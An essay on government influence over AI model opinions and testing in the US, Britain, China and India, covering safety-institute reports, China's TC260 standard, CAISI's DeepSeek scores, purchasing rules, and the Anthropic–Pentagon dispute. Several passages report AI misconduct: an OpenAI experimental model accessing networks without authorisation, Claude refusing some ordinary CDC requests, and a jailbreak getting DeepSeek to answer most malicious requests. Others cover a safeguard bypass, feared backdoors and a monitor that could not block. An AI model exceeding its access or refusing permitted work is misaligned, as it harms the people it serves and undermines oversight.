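In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1. They covered biology, cybersecurity and software but this time did not test safeguards, and OpenAI gave them a version without all the protections planned for the public. The model solved 45 percent of the 40 hacking challenges, ten percentage points more than the best model they compared it with. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. CISA had flagged political speech before, forwarding election posts to social media platforms until 2022, but its published role in this test was limited to reviewing the hacking challenges.

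Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is appropriate for release. The reports show that the planned tests covered only security. They contain much less about what officials told the companies, because the institutes published their methods and scores but not their conversations. The British institute also withheld its biology findings on both models. No public evidence suggests that officials raised the models' answers to political questions with either company.

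### The House Judiciary Committee's accusation

In the same month as the o1 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The committee accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. Its evidence was mainly public policy: the administration's efforts to make companies reduce bias in their models, federal grants for software to detect misinformation, and cooperation with foreign regulators. The committee wanted the government to stay out of developers' decisions about misinformation and bias.

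The committee was right that the administration had leverage and that its aims went beyond security. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. It also directed agencies to advance equity and civil rights in their work on AI. A company that had to report to the department and knew the president's wishes had some reason to listen if an official mentioned bias.

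The accusation does not fit the published tests. HarmBench included a ready-made set of misinformation requests, but the institutes left it out. The committee's case also did not rest on a message from a tester asking for a different answer. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, was still asking technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI. His evidence supports the claim that the administration wanted models that were less biased, by its own idea of bias, and was prepared to say so, but it doesn't show that officials used safety testing to get them.

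### How China assesses a service before release

China issued rules on generative AI in July 2023, a few days before Biden's announcement. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the service to the public. The rules did not specify what a company had to measure.

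The national standards committee TC260 supplied the numbers for the assessment in February 2024, in a technical document titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for the assessment. The document names Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and a police research institute among its drafters, so some of the companies being assessed helped write the test.

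A company starts with its training data. It must reject any source if more than 5 percent of its material is "illegal and unhealthy", and may not train on information the state has blocked. Staff then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it should update every week.

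Next the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Western compliance departments would recognize many of these, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including subverting state power, undermining national unity, harming the image of the state, and promoting terrorism and pornography. Each of the eight needs at least 50 questions, so together they account for at least 400. The company draws 1,000 questions at random, and human reviewers must find at least 90 percent of the answers free of all 31 risks. It repeats the test with keyword searches and with an automated classifier, using the same pass mark.

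In a separate test of refusals, the company compiles 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. TC260 requires the permitted set to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

The cap on refusals prevents developers from satisfying the regulator by making their models decline every question about politics. A model has to discuss the political system without harming the image of the state. TC260 also tells providers to check what users type in order to guide the model towards "positive" content. These requirements steer the viewpoints a model expresses, and the tests for them have a set sample size and pass mark.

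TC260 gives weapons far less attention. In one sentence, it asks providers to consider whether people could use their models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but neither danger is among the 31 risks, so the question banks need not cover them. The American and British institutes spent most of their effort on these subjects.

The company may run the whole assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it runs the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal compliance must sign the report, which goes to the regulator with the filing. The document describes itself as a reference for the authorities, and it does not make rejection automatic after a poor result.

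In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had made ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies submit to a mandatory review in which officials put batches of questions to each model. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reprints the opening of the article. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reports that some of the questions concerned President Xi Jinping, and The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* notes that officials also looked at training data and safety procedures.

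An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were never very clear. Staff asked people at other companies what to do, guessed, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. The company knew the pass marks but still had to work out what officials disliked. According to the CAC, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

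*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard based on TC260's document, took effect in November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks, makes the 90 percent pass rate a requirement, and moves the 95 and 5 percent refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods. The question banks must now cover every language and medium that a service supports, which makes it harder to censor a model only in Chinese. But the requirements no longer include the instruction to guide models towards positive content.

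The American editors who translated the standard doubt whether the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models. The political categories are probably the most likely to be enforced, because officials check those answers themselves.

### How the resulting models answer

Outside audits have found behaviour consistent with such a process. In January 2025 Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, sent DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. The model refused about 85 percent of them, often while reciting the official position. Promptfoo had chosen the subjects to provoke refusals, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model refuses in ordinary use.

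The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu made a better comparison by putting the same 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent and Baidu's 32 percent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. The 5 percent limit on refusals applies only to questions that the state wants answered, so these rates don't mean the Chinese companies broke it. CAISI has since also tested Chinese models for political content.

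The audits cannot show that the CAC's review caused any particular refusal. Chinese models learn partly from text that censors have already filtered, and a company might avoid dangerous subjects even if nobody tested for them. But Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models were also more restrictive in English, where the training text is much more varied. This suggests that developers intervened deliberately.

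Some of the pressure may also come from colleagues rather than officials. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) examined C-Eval and CMMLU, two benchmarks that seem to come from university researchers and reflect a shared view of how a model should discuss China's political system. DeepSeek, Tencent and other developers advertise scores in the 80s and 90s on both. Another China Media Project report, *Guided Intelligence*, describes cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which people adapted Chinese models to censor material on human rights. When anyone may download a model's weights, the effects of a domestic review can therefore remain in the copies used abroad, and new owners can add their own restrictions.

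### India's advisory of March 2024

In February 2024, when India had no testing programme, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but it was more careful when the user asked the same about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said on social media that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political subjects.

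On March 1, seven weeks before voting began in a general election, India's technology ministry sent platforms an advisory. It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering users in India any AI model that was still under test or unreliable. They also had to label such models as fallible, make sure their AI did not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections, and report back within fifteen days.

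The ministry did not say how it would judge reliability or decide whether to grant permission. Like the FCC's notice on drug lyrics, the advisory banned nothing by name, but every recipient knew which answer had prompted it. Founders and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar said that the permission requirement was aimed at large platforms rather than start-ups. He also described the advisory as a signal of future regulation, which left companies to decide how much legal force it had. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labeling requirement and the instructions on bias and elections.

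Google announced that same month that Gemini would decline many questions about the Indian election. It had already said in December 2023 that it would restrict such questions ahead of the coming year's elections, so the advisory was not necessarily the cause. The correction to Gemini's answer about Modi is stronger evidence of government influence, because Google made it after a minister publicly accused the company of breaking the law. But Google also had its own reason to correct it, since Gemini had treated similar questions about different leaders inconsistently.

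### Scope, publication and power to block release

| Country | Written scope | What officials published | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Security domains and safeguards in the test reports; bias also in the 2023 commitments | Methods and scores, but not exchanges with companies | None under the 2024 agreements |
| Britain | Security domains and safeguards in the test reports; bias and persuasion also in the founding plan | Methods and many scores, but not the biology findings or private questions | None |
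| China | 31 risks, with eight under socialist core values | Pass marks and lists of approved services, but not each model's results | Yes, for services open to the public |
| India | Unreliable models, bias and elections, with no test | Instructions to platforms, but no criteria for permission | Asserted on March 1, 2024, and dropped on March 15 |

China wrote down the scope of its review in more detail than any other government, and the review still covers opinions. A written scope therefore does not by itself keep opinions out, though it lets outsiders see that they are included. A Chinese developer can also look up the pass mark, whereas an Indian developer in early March 2024 could judge what was acceptable only from a minister's anger.

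The American and British tests did not cover opinions because the institutes chose to measure other things, and the companies could have declined to take part. But neither institute had announced a rule against political questions. The commitments and the British founding plan both mentioned bias, and the testers' collection already included HarmBench's misinformation requests. A new director could have included them in the tests by changing a test plan, without a change in the law.

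## Official demands about model opinions, 2025 and 2026

Within days of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The Biden administration had also wanted less biased models, but was mostly concerned with discrimination against groups of people. Trump's officials used "bias" to mean political slant, particularly to the left. Over the following year, they wrote this concern into a research agreement and federal purchasing rules. Other politicians, who had no role in testing AI, raised it in letters to AI companies.

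### A new agreement and a new name for the testers

The AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of outside organisations under a standard research agreement, and NIST sent the members a revised version in early March 2025. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told partner scientists to remove "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In the new version, NIST reportedly also asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, observed that the president's directive was now reaching scientists at an institute that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

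The revised agreement covered joint research, while the institute tested unreleased models under separate 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. No public evidence suggests that the institute used the new wording to ask either company for different answers. Still, researchers who aim to reduce ideological bias, rather than just measure it, are committed to changing how models answer.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He did not name a safety test that had censored anything, and the long test reports from 2024 do not describe one.

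Lutnick gave the centre a mostly narrow mandate. According to a news report on longform.social (2025), he wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But he also asked it to investigate "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, which testers could hardly do without reading the systems' answers to political questions.

### Scoring DeepSeek on Communist Party narratives

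CAISI published its first results of this kind on September 30, 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, so it compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the work was ordinary capability and security testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

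For the political test, evaluators asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. They checked each answer for Chinese Communist Party talking points. A model's score is the average percentage of those talking points it agrees with.

CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In English, the gap was therefore closer to two to one.

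Language mattered even more in the centre's next evaluation, of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the model a score of about 26 percent in Chinese but 7 percent in English. The evaluators had added questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a May 2026 report on a newer DeepSeek model, covers capability and cost but gives no political score.

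Testing Chinese models this way has a reasonable security justification. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had called DeepSeek a profound threat, partly because its model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law." A government that can alter what foreign users read about Taiwan can use the model for propaganda, and users who do not know about the changes cannot take them into account.

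The score measures what a model says and does not show who made it say so. A model that had absorbed a talking point from ordinary text would score the same as one whose developer had followed orders from Beijing. The American models presumably got their 2 to 3 percent from ordinary text. The FBI's warnings about Russian troll accounts, by contrast, depended on who ran the accounts.

The evaluators also had to decide which narratives were misleading. That is easy when a model's output denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but much harder when it takes a position on who should govern Taiwan.

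CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek tested the model's opinions for security purposes. CAISI published the results and made no apparent attempt to get DeepSeek to change its answers, so the evaluation was not viewpoint steering. Lutnick did use the report to promote American products, saying it showed that "American AI dominates." The method would work just as well on an unreleased American model and with a different list of talking points, including an American party's. There is no public evidence that CAISI has tried this.

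### The order against "woke AI"

The Trump administration addressed the opinions of American AI models through federal purchasing rules. Trump signed an order on July 23, 2025, after telling an audience in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," as WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more restrained. Trump conceded in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace, and he applied the new rules only to language models that federal agencies buy.

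Agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

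Under that last exception, a vendor can meet the order's neutrality principle fairly easily by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. A company that publishes a detailed statement of its model's values can argue that it already complies, even if officials dislike those values.

Trump's examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Those were factual errors, and an agency would have good reason to avoid a model that made them. But the order, which names no dogma from the right, also counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. Scholars disagree about these concepts, and a model that explained them fairly might still displease an official who read the order literally.

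Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI." This omission makes the guidance more even-handed than the order, although the guidance did not amend it.

### What vendors must disclose

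An agency buying a language model must now request four things from the vendor:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary document, usually called a model or system card, covering matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Vought also listed additional information that agencies can request if they think they need it, including system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of the vendor's own tests for political bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. He advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

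The memo lists bias tests only as optional, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated it by describing it as an instruction to vendors to measure and disclose political bias. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a poor way to catch a slanted model, but it limits officials' opportunities to steer a model's viewpoints, because they don't write the political questions or mark the answers.

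Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practical. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order it can charge the vendor for removing the system. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

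The memo does not apply to agencies' work on general methods for testing AI. Vought's example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. So the memo does not make CAISI responsible for enforcing neutrality, but it does not forbid the centre to test opinions either.

### The government as a customer

Brookings published a commentary calling the purchasing policy top-down censorship and a violation of the First Amendment. The objection is too broad if it means that the government can't consider a model's opinions when buying one. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public is choosing how to speak for itself, and like any other customer, it may reasonably refuse a product whose answers would dispute its policies.

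American courts are more suspicious when the government uses its money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its programme paid for, but it could not require the groups to profess a belief to take part. By the same reasoning, an agency has a strong legal basis for specifying the answers it wants from its own copy of a model, but a much weaker one for demanding changes to the version that the public uses.

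Trump's order could affect public versions of a model, though it doesn't require changes to them, because it covers how the developer built the model as well as how the agency's copy behaves. Training a leading model is expensive, so a company would rather not train a second one for federal customers. If it alters its main model to satisfy an agency, all users get the altered answers. A company can avoid this by adjusting only the government's system prompt, and Vought's optional list mentions such customisable instructions. But the experiments with Grok suggested that a prompt may not fully override what a model learned in training.

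AI companies have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in the same month that Trump signed the order, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, over what Claude refuses to do, put far more than one contract at risk.

Federal employees might also use the required reporting channel to complain about a model's opinions, and the vendor could lose its contract as a result. Unlike a remark on a testing call, such a complaint would be in writing and cite a published rule, so the vendor could dispute it and an investigator could find it later.

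### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A conservative media group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and several had put Trump last. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem and his Jewish family members, and called the chatbot's answers "openly biased."

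Bailey asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people because of their politics. He also requested all documents about how the chatbot came to rank Trump unfavourably and about suppressing "any particular input" to produce a curated answer. Platformer pointed out that the second request could cover nearly everything a company had written about training its models.

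In the letter, Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" with his questions, much as Rhode Island's commission had asked a book wholesaler for his "cooperation." He did not ask for a different ranking. He mentioned that Missouri's consumer protection law allowed him to investigate false advertising, and he suggested that the company could lose its immunity under Section 230 if its answers were biased.

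The second danger, losing Section 230 protection, was mostly unfounded. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, explained that Section 230 protects companies that host other people's content, whether or not the companies are neutral. It may not cover text that a company's own chatbot generates, but that doesn't depend on how the chatbot ranked Trump.

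Bailey's office was also careless with the evidence. It told Microsoft in the letter that Copilot was one of three chatbots that had ranked Trump last, but the office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* named the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

Bailey defended the letters as consumer protection, arguing that chatbots which deceive people through manipulated fact-checking may break Missouri law. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025) supported him and presented the issue as a hostile worldview rather than a few isolated errors. The principle behind his defence is sound, because a company that advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to disparage one politician might well be deceiving its customers, and a state could investigate.

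But Bailey had no evidence of such an instruction, only an unfavourable ranking, which, as Brown argues, depends on values and has no objectively correct answer. Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not allow him to threaten an investigation to change how a product ranks the president. She and Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thought the companies would be in a strong legal position after *NRA v. Vullo*.

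The companies did not test this in public. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply when Platformer asked. Douek said that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if companies' political incentives favour appeasement.

FIRE, a free-speech group that opposed the letters, reports in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed. FIRE believes the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its chatbot's answers, but gives no evidence that OpenAI did so. Because Bailey published his letters, anyone could at least ask the chatbots the same question again and check whether the answers had changed. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey also cited his office's lawsuit against the Biden administration, which he accused of "browbeating social media companies."

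State officials have since used similar powers over a security problem. In August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states, including Missouri, wrote to OpenAI after one of its experimental models gained unauthorised access to several computer networks (State attorneys general, 2026). They demanded that the company stop the tests responsible until it could show that it had them under control. Alabama then issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). These officials were blunter than Bailey, but they were asking about an intrusion that investigators could verify, and OpenAI could satisfy them without changing a model's opinions.

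### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

On October 29, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how the Biden administration had informally pressured technology companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained there about Gemma, a family of Google models that developers can download and build on. Gemma had generated a false statement that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that inventing facts was a known problem with language models. Blackburn told him to "shut it down," according to her office.

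The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with a second example. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had made up a story about a state trooper and linked to news articles that did not exist. It set the story during a 1987 election campaign, though Blackburn first ran for the office in question in 1998. She gave Google a week to explain the error, describe how it removed political bias from its models, and list measures to prevent similar falsehoods.

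Blackburn published the letter on a Friday. A few hours later, Google announced that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Although a single senator can't fine a company or ban its product, Blackburn could question Google's executives in public and propose laws, and her party controlled both houses of Congress.

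Google gave a different reason for the withdrawal. In posts quoted by VentureBeat, the company said that non-developers had been using AI Studio to ask Gemma factual questions, which it had never intended, and that it wanted to prevent confusion. Developers could still use the model through Google's API. Blackburn wrote on X that Google had removed Gemma after she "demanded the company take it down," according to WTMA. Both accounts may be true. The timing strongly suggests that her letter had some influence, but the letter also drew attention to a real fault that Google would not have wanted users to keep seeing.

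Blackburn's complaint raised two separate issues. The first was that Gemma had invented a crime. A company should correct that whoever the victim is, and an official who asks for the correction is not asking the company to change a model's viewpoint. The second was her claim that Google's models show "a consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures." Her evidence for this was much weaker because she did not compare the models' answers about conservatives with their answers about Democrats.

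Castro (2025) made that comparison in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*. Only the smallest model in the newest Gemma generation produced the false accusation, and it gave nearly identical answers when he asked the same question about several Democratic senators. This was a quick check, and he did not say how many senators he tried, but it suggests that the model was unreliable about politicians in general.

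Google told Blackburn that such errors were unavoidable and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. In a second letter, Blackburn argued that Google clearly knew how to prevent the accusation, because its main model, Gemini, did not make it. That was a fair point about safeguards, although a model small enough to run on a phone can't store as many facts as Gemini. She then broadened her demand, telling Google to shut down its AI models "completely" until it could control them.

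Google withdrew a model from a website, where other people had been using it for work that did not involve senators. It did not change any of the model's political opinions. Companies under pressure may prefer to withdraw a model because doing so is quick and spares them from defending any particular answer.

### Whether a model's answers are protected speech

If courts decided that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI outputs, developers and users would lose their best argument against a law letting officials dictate those outputs, and against informal threats like those that *Vullo* forbids. FIRE argues that nothing would then stop officials from dictating outputs, but that goes too far, since they would still need such a law.

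Courts have said little so far about whether a chatbot's output is speech. The most discussed ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a Florida boy who killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question.

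Developers have the most natural claim to a right of their own. FIRE compares the engineers who build a model to writers and directors. The comparison is strongest where a company has decided how its model should treat a subject, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their published documents. It's weaker for an answer that nobody at the company chose or foresaw, such as Gemma's story about the state trooper, which Google would be unlikely to describe as its own message.

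The Supreme Court addressed a related issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024. The majority said that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better political balance. Justice Barrett agreed but questioned whether a platform still expresses itself if it leaves those choices to an AI system.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, as it protects what they make with other tools, but does not give the model rights of its own. They also think it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over export controls on encryption software, in which a district court treated program code as speech. The case never produced a binding appeals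 ruling, and later courts have considered how much a program communicates ideas and how much it simply performs a function.

The user theory suits a campaign worker who asks a chatbot to draft a speech. It is less helpful to someone who asks which president was best and reads the answer, since that person hasn't said much and would rely on the right to receive information.

In 1965, the Supreme Court recognised Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. A federal law had required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Corliss Lamont, who had been sent a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued and won. His case suggests that Americans have a right to read DeepSeek's answers even if they repeat the Chinese government's position. CAISI's evaluation did not interfere with that right, because it informed people about the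 models without restricting their use.

However, a listener's right is hard to use against informal pressure because *Murthy* limited listeners' lawsuits. Developers are better placed to sue, but the four companies that received Bailey's letters did not.

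## Two federal disputes over what Claude refuses, 2026

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to refuse less, and excluded it from defence work in a dispute over two limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic then filed two court cases on the same day in March 2026. Three months later the Commerce Department, which wanted Anthropic to refuse more, cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models because researchers had found a way around a safeguard.

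### The talks over weapons and surveillance

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Claude Gov had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company relied instead on a usage policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it could not directly see how the military used the model.

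Claude had already refused some of the CDC's requests in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" for a new deployment on a military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered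 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Lawmakers and courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits gains some control over operations without answering to voters. Michael told the court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could reasonably be alarmed by that expectation.

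Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against some government uses of AI, and newspapers reported on the talks. At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

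### The supply-chain-risk designation

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence. Civilian agencies, including the federal personnel office and the housing finance regulator, began dropping Claude the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

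He relied on two laws. Congress passed the first after becoming concerned in 2010 that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems through a supplier. The second, from 2018, covers similar risks in federal purchasing. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, said it was rarely used and that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

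The government's reasons came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after the announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that a hostile supplier could hide biases or backdoors in a model that nobody can fully inspect. He also complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation, a reference to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another software company. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

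Government lawyers later dropped the claim about mid-operation sabotage because Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. They argued instead that the company might secretly train a future version to reflect its "moral and policy judgments".

This argument is about model values. Anthropic openly trains Claude on a statement of values, and a military customer has good reason to ask whether a new version will quietly decline certain tasks. But the Pentagon could already check, because its staff and outside cloud providers tested every new Claude model on realistic tasks before approving it. The Pentagon also decided when to install each one. Lin found no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change, and the government did not claim that its own audit had found any tampering. The government's lawyers also conceded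 that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left them arguing that they could not trust the company.

### Retaliation and coercion

An official coerces a speaker by threatening a penalty to change what the speaker will say next, and retaliates by imposing a penalty for something the speaker has already said. The parties in a coercion case such as *NRA v. Vullo* often dispute whether the official made a threat at all, whereas in a retaliation case the penalty is usually obvious and they dispute the reason for it.

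Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum was a threat, but he was demanding contract terms, which Anthropic could have accepted while continuing to criticise him. Anthropic therefore argued mainly that the government had punished it for its public criticism.

To win, it had to show that the First Amendment protected what it had said, that the penalty would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the penalty. The government could still defend itself by proving that it would have imposed the same penalty without that motive, not merely that it could have.

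On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic had met this test. Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

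The difficult issue was whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech or for its refusal to sign. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that punishing a company for declining to take part in something does not necessarily punish speech, but treated the officials' insults as near-admissions that they were angry partly about Anthropic's views. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that nobody had penalised the company until it rejected the contract.

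Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government on this point, since he had made the penalty depend on the contract. Lin thought the government had conceded that signing would not have protected Anthropic, because government lawyers said the company could still have altered a future model. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, since Hegseth had told Anthropic three days earlier how to avoid the designation.

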